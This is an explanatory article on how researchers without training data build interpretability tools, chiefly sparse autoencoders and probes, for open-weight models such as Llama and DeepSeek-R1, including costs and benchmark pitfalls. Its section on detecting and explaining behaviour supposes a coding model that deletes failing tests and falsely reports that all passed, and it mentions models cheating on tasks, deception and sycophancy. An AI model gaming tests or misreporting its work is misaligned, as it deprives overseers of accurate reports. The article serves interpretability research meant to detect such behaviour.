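# Building interpretability tools for a language model from its weights alone

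## What do the weights give an outsider, and what do they leave out?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The download usually does not include the text that the model learned from. Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, and much of it consists of examining the numbers the model computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. Even a model's developers do not start out knowing these things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people design the training procedure but do not specify what a model will learn from it.

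An outsider is a person or group that has a model's weights but did not help train it and cannot see its training data or logs. Outsiders have still built tools for reading the internal activity of open models. How much computing, text and expertise does this take? Do the tools show why a model misbehaves, or only that it does?

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, one of the smaller Llama models, has 32 layers and carries 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language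 Models*, 2024). Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Inside a layer, attention heads come first. They bring in information from elsewhere in the text: a head gives each token so far a weight and adds up a weighted mix of the numbers at those positions. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token on its own. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to the residual stream, a running vector, one per token, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a communication channel that the components of all the layers share. If $h_\ell$ is that vector after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

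$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where the attention term also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. Follow this back to the first layer and the vector turns out to be the token's starting numbers plus everything that the layers have added since. The additive picture goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Researchers lean on it heavily, because it lets them take the sum apart and ask what one layer or one attention head contributed.

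An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a thousand tokens produce 32,000 activations in its residual stream, each 4,096 numbers long. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1, the single MLP is replaced by a "mixture of experts", many parallel MLPs of which only a few run for any given token. DeepSeek-V3 still has a residual stream, so its activations can be recorded in the same way.

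### What a chat window hides

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts an outside examiner's access to a model into levels. With black-box access, such as a chat window, the examiner types something and reads the reply. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word. White-box access covers the weights, the activations and the gradients (which show how a small change to any number in the model would shift the output), and lets the examiner fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples.

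Anyone who has downloaded the weights has white-box access and needs nobody's permission to use it. They can run any text through the model, as often as their hardware allows, and save every activation. Examiners who use a developer's interface face obstacles even when they only want outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) mentions that safety filters around a deployed model can hide its capabilities, and that rate limits can leave too few answers for sound statistics. A downloaded copy has no rate limit, and no filter beyond whatever training has built into the weights.

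Someone who has the weights can also stop the computation partway, change an activation, and let the remaining layers run on the changed numbers. A chat user cannot do this, because they can change only the words. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. An experimenter records the activations while a model completes "the capital of Italy is", inserts them one place at a time into a run on "the capital of France is", and notes where the swap turns "Paris" into "Rome". Those places matter to the difference between the two answers. The experiment cannot detect what the two runs have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

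*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a tool built by Goodfire, an interpretability company separate from Meta. Goodfire recorded activations at layer 19 of the chat version of Llama-3-8B and trained the tool on them to pick out individual concepts. Visitors to a website could then turn those concepts up or down and watch the replies change. A student who downloads Llama has more access to its internals than professional evaluators usually have to those of closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that these evaluators rarely, if ever, receive access to a model's internals or its training data.

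### Neurons, features and superposition

Recording activations is easy. Reading them is hard, and the first difficulty is to decide what to read. The obvious unit is the neuron. An MLP in its standard form computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where the $W$s and $b$s are weights and $\sigma$ is a simple function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is one neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe how convenient it would be if every neuron stood for one thing, so that in an ideal image classifier one neuron would respond only to the color red and another only to a left-facing curve. Many real neurons respond strongly to several things that seem to have nothing to do with each other. Researchers call them polysemantic, and a list of the neurons active on a given token tells a reader rather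 little.

So attention has shifted to features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a recognizable concept: a pattern across all 4,096 numbers instead of any single one. If concepts are directions, then an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them,

$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \alpha_3\phi_3 + \dots,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. Barez and colleagues ask for more than a match between a direction and a concept. Strengthening or weakening the direction should also change the behavior that goes with the concept.

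The superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents more features, such as concepts, than its activations have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up part of the features it overlaps with.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show why such packing can work anyway. Suppose two concepts share a single number, which the first raises by 1 and the second lowers by 1. A positive value then means the first concept is present, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both concepts appear together and cancel out. If each appears independently with probability $p$, the reading recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variation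 in each concept. That share is about 99% for concepts that appear on one token in a hundred, and zero for concepts that appear half the time. Packing therefore works well when concepts are rare, as most are in most text. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, though these can also arise in other ways, and it is still a disputed hypothesis for large language models.

Researchers mostly use two tools to read features. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on activations from labeled examples to detect one property, such as deception. It can find only what they already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. It needs no labels and can find concepts that nobody had in mind, but researchers must then work out what each feature represents.

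Most probes are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and they can miss information when two concepts share one number. Shi and colleagues show that a linear reading of that number never recovers more than half of the variation in either concept, however rare the concepts are. This matters for a test that Casper and colleagues propose for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They argue that if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against political pandering than a collection of chat transcripts. They may be right, but the failure of a linear probe would not be enough, because the information could be present in a form that the probe cannot recover.

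### What stays with the developer

The weights contain none of what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" information, which an examiner might also want: training data, source code, documentation, training settings, deployment details and internal test results. The largest omission is the training data, which even auditors with white-box access typically do not see, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). This matters because some problems are easiest to see in the data. Casper and colleagues cite two audits of widely used training sets that found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

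The weights also don't come with labeled examples of misbehavior. A developer that has caught its model cheating on programming tasks has the transcripts and can train a probe on them. An outsider has to find or create such cases first. Developers also generally keep their own interpretability tools and notes private. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders also lack logs and "helpful-only" models, which are versions of released models without the training to refuse harmful requests.

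An outsider may also lack earlier versions of the model. The base model is the version that exists after training on bulk text and before the developer trains it to hold a conversation, and checkpoints are copies saved during training. By comparing versions, a researcher can investigate when a behavior appeared and which stage of training introduced it. Meta published base versions of Llama 3, and DeepSeek published the base version of V3, but OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 without one. Intermediate checkpoints are released less often. A few research models, such as the Pythia family from the nonprofit EleutherAI, come with both checkpoints and training data, but they are small and old by current standards.

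Many people work under these limits, including university groups that study Llama and independent evaluators who test an open model without a contract with its developer. A company that runs an open model on its own servers is in nearly the same position, although it also has records of how the model behaves with its own customers. Anyone with a leaked or stolen copy of a closed model's weights is also an outsider, and can't realistically ask the developer questions.

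### Detecting, describing and explaining

Suppose a coding model reports that all tests passed when it has deleted the ones that failed. A probe might detect this through a score that rises as the model writes the false report. An SAE might describe what the model represents at that moment by showing an active feature that is otherwise found in texts about faked results. Explaining the behavior would require finding what caused the deletion. People often confuse detection, description and explanation, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the next.

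Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. In particular, some features may only recognize deception while other mechanisms produce it, and the two may be hard to tell apart. A model summarizing a novel about a con man would presumably activate the first kind. They add that a detector that responds to both can still be useful, since it catches the dangerous cases along with the harmless ones. That seems right, so a detection tool can be worth building even if it doesn't explain how the model works.

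Convincing descriptions of features are easy to produce, but they don't show that the model uses the features as described. Researchers usually write them by looking at the texts that activate a feature most. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this method often yields a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, and they treat every description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Goodfire found that adjusting some of its features reliably changed Llama's replies, while adjusting others that looked very similar had little or no effect.

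*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that predicts new cases and that researchers can test by intervening. Being able to change a model's behavior at will is a good start but doesn't meet this standard. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests, but the model could also represent refusal in other structures that they haven't noticed.

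"Why did it do that?" can also mean either "Which computation in this run led the model to delete the tests?" or "Why did training produce a model that deletes tests?" In principle, the outsider has everything needed to answer the first question on disk, because the model used no other numbers. The answer to the second depends on training data and rewards, which the weights do not include. An outsider can form a theory about them and perhaps test it on a smaller model, but cannot look them up.

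The origin of a misbehavior matters because experimenters who planted a flaw in a model know what they trained it to do, so they can judge whether an investigator's explanation is right. If the flaw arose on its own, there is no known answer to check the explanation against, often not even at the company that trained the model.

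## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on someone else's model?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires a copy of the model and a large body of text. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, using the weights Meta had published. They worked at Fudan University and two other institutes in Shanghai, and they put their SAEs and training code online.

### Picking a layer and recording activations

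An SAE reads activations from one place in the model, so its developers have to choose where. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained theirs five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They wanted a late layer because it should contain many features, but not one so late that it specializes in predicting the next token. Zhengfu He and colleagues avoided the choice by training SAEs in all 32 of Llama's layers, on the residual stream, on what the attention heads add to it, and on what the MLP adds to it. For each layer they also trained a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE that receives the MLP's input and has to predict its output. They trained two dictionaries at each of these 128 positions, one with 32K features and one with 128K, which is 8 and 32 times the number of values in an activation.

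Suites like this have become more common. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, including mixture-of-experts models.

He and colleagues used text from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers, in place of the training data they didn't have. They cut each document to 1,024 tokens, put Llama's begin-of-text marker in front of it, ran it through the model and kept the activations. They discarded the activations of the markers that begin and end a document, which turns out to matter a good deal.

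Activations from the same document resemble one another, so an SAE trained on them in order would get a long run of near-duplicates. The training program therefore collects activations from many documents in a buffer, which it shuffles and refills at regular intervals. The last step before training is to rescale the activations, because they are much larger at some positions in the model than at others. He and colleagues multiplied them by a constant that brought their average length to $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so that the same training settings could work at every position.

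### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two parts. For an activation $x$ with $D$ numbers and a dictionary of $F$ features, the encoder computes the feature strengths $f$ and the decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives each feature a score, and $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ that belongs to feature $i$, so the decoder's output is just a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the squared error small:

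$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

In this small example, the activation has four numbers, $x = (1.3,\ 3.3,\ 0.2,\ 2.4)$, and the dictionary has eight features. The trained encoder produces the scores in the first row of this table, and the decoder's bias is zero.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
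| After ReLU | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After TopK, $K=2$ | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| After JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With TopK, only features 2 and 6 survive. Let their directions be $d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 0)$ and $d_6 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$. The decoder then gives

$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,d_2 + 3.0\,d_6 = (1.2,\ 3.4,\ 0,\ 2.4),$$

which misses $x$ by $(0.1,\ -0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, a squared error of 0.06. Both features contribute to the second number, so nobody could have recovered either of them by looking at that number alone. The overlap is also why the encoder has weights of its own. A plain comparison of $x$ with $d_2$ would give 3.4 instead of 2.0, because it would pick up part of feature 6 as well.

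The loss has no term for whether features are meaningful. With no limit on the number of active features, an SAE could rebuild activations perfectly in endless ways that no human could interpret. Researchers hope that, when only a few features may be active, the lowest-loss way to rebuild an activation is to use the concepts that the model itself represents.

### Keeping the number of active features small

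Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, and added a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ to the loss. The penalty pushes features toward zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be active. If the right strength for a feature is 3.0 and its direction has length one, minimizing $(3.0 - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = 3.0 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the feature's strength is 2.8 instead of 3.0, and every reconstruction is slightly too weak.

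TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted for language models, needs no penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so a researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or the key word in a legal argument.

JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta$ of its own. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it as

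$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and they penalize the number of active features, not their size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f \rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert f \rVert_0$, usually called L0, counts the entries of $f$ that are not zero. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, so there is no shrinkage, and a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. The difficulty lies in training $\theta$. A tiny change in a threshold usually makes no difference to a given activation, so ordinary gradient descent gets no hint about which way to move it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by looking at activations whose scores fall in a narrow window around $\theta$. From these they estimate whether raising the threshold would save more in penalty than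 it would cost in reconstruction. On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, their SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK ones with the same number of active features.

He et al. used both methods in turn. They first trained with TopK and $K = 50$, ranking features by how much each would add to the reconstruction. They then replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold that leaves 50 features active on average, so a feature no longer drops out just because others are stronger on that token.

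### Training, and features that die

At the start of training, He and colleagues set the encoder's weights to the transpose of the decoder's, so that each feature responded to the direction it writes. They first allowed 4,096 active features per activation, then cut the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. When they instead used 50 from the beginning, some features became active only halfway through training.

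A feature that never makes it into the top $K$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and never improves. Researchers call such a feature dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of their features died if they did nothing to prevent it. They mention an earlier SAE from Anthropic in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

Their remedy is an extra loss called AuxK. The training program marks a feature as dead once 10 million tokens have gone by without activating it. It then takes the error that the live features leave behind, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and asks the 512 highest-scoring dead features to rebuild it as $\hat{e}$. The full loss becomes

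$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{32}.$$

Dead features thus get a gradient toward what the live features fail to reconstruct. AuxK adds about 10% to the computation. With AuxK and the matched starting weights, only 7% of the 16 million features in the group's largest SAE were dead.

Why do features die in the first place? Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of it to the average activation, $\mu$. Before training, when the biases are zero, a feature's score splits into a fixed part and a part that depends on the input:

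$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

Suppose one entry of the activation is about 1,000 on every token while the others vary by about 1. Before training begins, a feature whose weight on that entry is −0.01 has a score of about −10, which hardly any input can raise above zero, while a feature with a weight of +0.01 is active on every input. Subtracting $\mu$ from every activation removes the problem. For AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins, this cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

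SAEs are mostly easier to train on language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, and He and colleagues needed no auxiliary loss for Llama. They considered it healthy for about 10% of features not to activate over 100,000 tokens, since some concepts are that rare.

### Does the SAE rebuild the activations?

Researchers usually report three numbers. L0 is the average count of active features. Explained variance compares the error with the size of the activation,

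$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2},$$

which is 99.7% in the four-number example. Real SAEs do much worse: for the three residual-stream layers that He and colleagues plot, the figure is roughly 65% to 75%. The third number comes from putting $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$, letting the remaining layers run, and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. With the larger SAE at layer 15, Llama's prediction loss rises by 0.162. In a typical case the correct next token then gets about 15% less probability than before.

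A percentage score can make an SAE look better than it is. One common score measures how much of the damage from zeroing the activation the SAE's reconstruction avoids, and the largest GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream wrecks a model completely, so almost anything looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place. Their estimate was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, so what the SAE failed to capture evidently mattered a lot to the model's predictions.

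Two tests in *Llama Scope* help show whether an outsider can reuse someone else's SAEs. In one, He and colleagues took SAEs trained on 1,024-token passages and tried them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. Over the last 1,024 tokens of each document, the reconstruction error was on average 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. This decline is mild, but reasoning models often write much longer text.

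The other test was whether SAEs trained on the base version of Llama still work after fine-tuning, since most people want to study the chat version. He and colleagues ran 4,000 real chat histories through the chat version and applied the base model's SAEs to the activations. They found no significant deterioration except at the last layer. The layer-15 SAE raised the loss by only 0.090, compared with 0.162 on the base model. The researchers sensibly decline to conclude that it suits the chat model better, since reconstruction errors may simply raise the loss less on chat text. And if chat training introduced a rare bad behavior, the SAE could have no feature for it and still score well on average.

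### Labeling features with a language model

At this point the features are only numbered directions. 128,000 are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them, a method called automated interpretation. For each feature in a random sample of 768, He et al. collected the 20 passages that activated it most and sent them to GPT-4o, which described the common pattern and graded its clarity from 1 to 5. About 10% of the sampled features had no discernible pattern.

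However, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that descriptions written from top activations alone tend to be crisp but too narrow, fitting the strongest cases and failing on weaker ones. The group, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI, draws examples from the whole range of activations. They prompt Llama-3.1-70B to write a short description from 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating words marked. Sampling too evenly across the range can produce descriptions that are too broad to be informative.

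The next step is to grade each description. In OpenAI's original method, simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token. Paulo and colleagues replaced this with simpler tests. In detection, the grader sees whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a saving of roughly 150-fold, which makes it practical to grade whole dictionaries. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings also correlated more closely with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69) than with simulation scores (0.60).

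The grader should also see passages where the feature does not activate. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" got a high simulation score, although it is too broad. A detection test that included a sentence about a bus stop would have revealed the mistake.

Some features are hard to understand from the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B whose activating inputs formed no simple pattern, but which made the model produce words about reputation when they strengthened it. For such features they proposed intervention scoring, which strengthens the feature while the model writes and checks whether the resulting text makes the description easier to guess. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests descriptions against both a feature's inputs and its effect on outputs. A language model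 writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the target model processes all ten. *SAEExplainer* then steers the model with the feature and compares the results with texts steered with random features.

### Goodfire's two SAEs

Goodfire, the company behind the steering website for Llama 3, made different choices from the Shanghai group. It trained each SAE on a single layer of a chat model, using real conversations from the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025), the SAE for the 8B model covers layer 19 and averages 91 active features per token, while the one for the 70B model covers layer 50 of 80 and averages 121. Researchers have since used the 70B SAE in auditing experiments.

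The downloadable versions of these SAEs are missing part of each dictionary. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) reports that the company removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. The removed features include dead ones and ones for harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. Someone investigating misbehavior might want the missing features, which safety researchers can request, according to Goodfire's model card. The card also refers readers to Goodfire's online service for the feature labels, but the company deprecated that service in February 2026, so a newcomer may have to label the dictionary again.

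Goodfire tested steering by using another language model, Claude, to grade the results. In one demonstration, Goodfire asked the 70B model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. The style changed fully at a strength of about 0.5. At 1.4, every factual claim in the answer was wrong, but the grade was still high because the grading instructions covered coherence and pirate talk, not factual accuracy.

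### When a few huge numbers dominate

Language models produce some activations with enormous values in a few entries, often at the first token of a text. These massive activations seem to give attention heads somewhere to attend when there is nothing useful to fetch. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) showed that they can badly distort both the training of an SAE and its scores.

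The scores are the simpler case. Let PC1 be the single direction along which activations vary most, and let $w_1$ be its share of the total variance. With massive activations, $w_1$ can reach 99.9%. An SAE that rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly will then report a tiny error whatever it does with everything else. If $U$ is the unexplained share of the total variance, the unexplained share outside PC1 is about

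$$\frac{U}{1 - w_1}.$$

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. Most of what a reader would want to know about the text is presumably in the variance outside that component.

During training, an SAE can learn to rebuild PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with dozens that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK doesn't favor either solution, so each training run produces a different set of features. Removing any one of those dozens disrupts the cancellation and harms the model, which makes the feature look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important had no counterpart in a second training run. Features chosen at random had counterparts far more often.

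Llama 3.1 is less affected, with 56% of the top 50 recurring for the 8B model and 38% for the 70B model. Its massive activations sit mainly at the first token, and leaving that token out lowers PC1's share in the 8B model from 97% to 3%. *Llama Scope* had left that token out, which probably explains why its SAEs' errors outside PC1 were only slightly higher than the reported ones. The check did not include Goodfire's SAEs, but Goodfire had noticed that features for special formatting tokens were separate from the rest on its map, and suggested their very large size as one possible reason.

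Omitting the first token is not always enough. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance afterwards. Delisle and Tan therefore recommend bypassing PC1 by subtracting its component from every activation, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the component back during reconstruction. With this change, at least 73% of the top 50 features recurred between runs in every affected model, and the error outside PC1 fell by up to a third. For an existing SAE, ignoring features that point noticeably along PC1 when ranking features by importance helps. A small penalty on feature strengths also works. In GPT-2, it raised the share of features that recurred from 6% to 95%, which is a point in favor of the old ReLU recipe, since that recipe includes such a penalty.

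### Doubts about the benchmarks

Most researchers use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, to compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these tests by repeating each one on the same SAE, tracking scores while SAEs trained, and using artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for which the true features are known.

Two tests failed as measures of SAE quality. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, then deletes the features tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the features tied to one category and checks that probes for other categories keep working. With 500 features deleted, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained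 one. Chanin advises against using either test.

The other tests are usable but noisy. Chanin trained four slight variants of one design three times each, and on many of the tests a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Much of the reported progress in SAE design rests on single comparisons of about this size. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing, which measures whether a handful of features is enough to recognize a property such as the language of a text. This version uses 113 datasets, up from 5 in the older one. Chanin's results suggest using many more datasets per test and averaging over several training runs before deciding which design is best. Reconstruction error distinguished the SAEs more clearly than any of these tests, but massive activations can distort it.

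### Different features from the same data

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, which affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, and matched their features by the angle between directions. For a 131K-feature SAE on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other run. Even with nine SAEs for the smaller Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with more features overlapped less. Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions, but that doesn't show another run would find them.

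This is a problem for anyone who wants an inventory of a model's concepts, because another SAE might have a feature for deception even if the first one doesn't.

Later work is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features returned in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and deleting them harmed the model's predictions less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the SAE dictionary had only 16,384 features, so the results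 for a large Llama model could well be worse.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose pooling the features from several runs, removing duplicates, and initializing a new SAE with the ones that recur most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. This requires training several SAEs to get one. A precaution that needs less compute is for an outsider to train a second SAE and check whether the feature of interest appears in it too.

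### Readable features and useful ones

An SAE with clearer features is only somewhat more likely to be better for changing a model's behavior. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three open models. They scored each SAE on how predictable its features were from their descriptions, and on how well it worked for steering, which adds a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.30. This means that in a pair of SAEs, the one with the more predictable features was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

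Part of the trouble is that many readable features do little when someone turns them up. Wang and colleagues therefore select features by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities. For the $k$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, they compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

with and without the feature strengthened, and keep the features for which $C_k$ changes most in either direction. Steering scores came out about 53% higher than with the best earlier method of selection. Among the features chosen this way, the link between readability and steering disappeared altogether.

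Detecting a behavior may require a different SAE from changing it. Goodfire found that steering works better with smaller, sparser dictionaries from a model's middle layers, and expects classification to benefit from larger ones from early or late layers. It suggests that SAEs that span several layers, or contain dictionaries of several sizes, might eventually serve both purposes.

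## What does this cost in computing and storage, and how was it done for DeepSeek-R1?

An outsider who trains an SAE has to run the model to produce activations, store the activations, and train the dictionary of features. The computing needed to run the model depends mainly on the model's size. Storage depends on how long the activations are and how many layers the outsider records, and the computing needed for training depends on the size of the dictionary. For one layer of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, running the model takes most of the computing.

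### An estimate for DeepSeek-R1

R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, 61 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, because most layers contain 257 experts and use only nine of them per token.

The figures below are rough estimates from those dimensions, not reported measurements. They assume a billion tokens of text, 16-bit numbers (two bytes each) and a dictionary of 65,536 features, about nine for every number in an activation.

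When the model runs, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the total is

$$2 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times 10^9 = 7.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

This leaves out the comparisons that attention heads make between tokens, which add to the cost on long texts. Storing the activations of one layer takes

$$10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 14.3 \text{ TB.}$$

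The SAE's encoder and decoder each have $7{,}168 \times 65{,}536 \approx 470$ million weights, or 940 million together. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to work out the gradients:

$$6 \times (9.4 \times 10^8) \times 10^9 \approx 5.6 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations.}$$

That is less than a tenth of the computation for running R1. The two would be equal with a dictionary of about 860,000 features. With TopK, a program can also skip the features set to zero, so training should take somewhat less computation than this.

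| Estimate for a billion tokens | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Running R1 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Storing the activations | 14.3 TB | 875 TB |
| Training 65,536 features per layer | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations |

Running R1 takes the same amount of computation in both columns because a full run computes every layer's activations anyway. A researcher who wants only layer 37 can stop each run there and save nearly 40% of that computation. With all 61 layers, training the dictionaries takes more than four times as much computation as running the model, and the activations no longer fit on the storage a small group is likely to own. The group could avoid storing them by training the dictionaries while R1 runs, but then every change to the training settings would require running R1 again.

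Memory is a separate obstacle. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, but any expert might be needed next, so all 671 billion have to be in memory. At one byte each they take up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB on a common type of server with eight 80 GB GPUs. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM, recommends eight Nvidia H200s or eight AMD MI300Xs. Four of Nvidia's newer B200s are enough for a version with weights rounded to four bits. Rounding changes the activations a little, so it makes sense to train the SAE on the version one plans to study.

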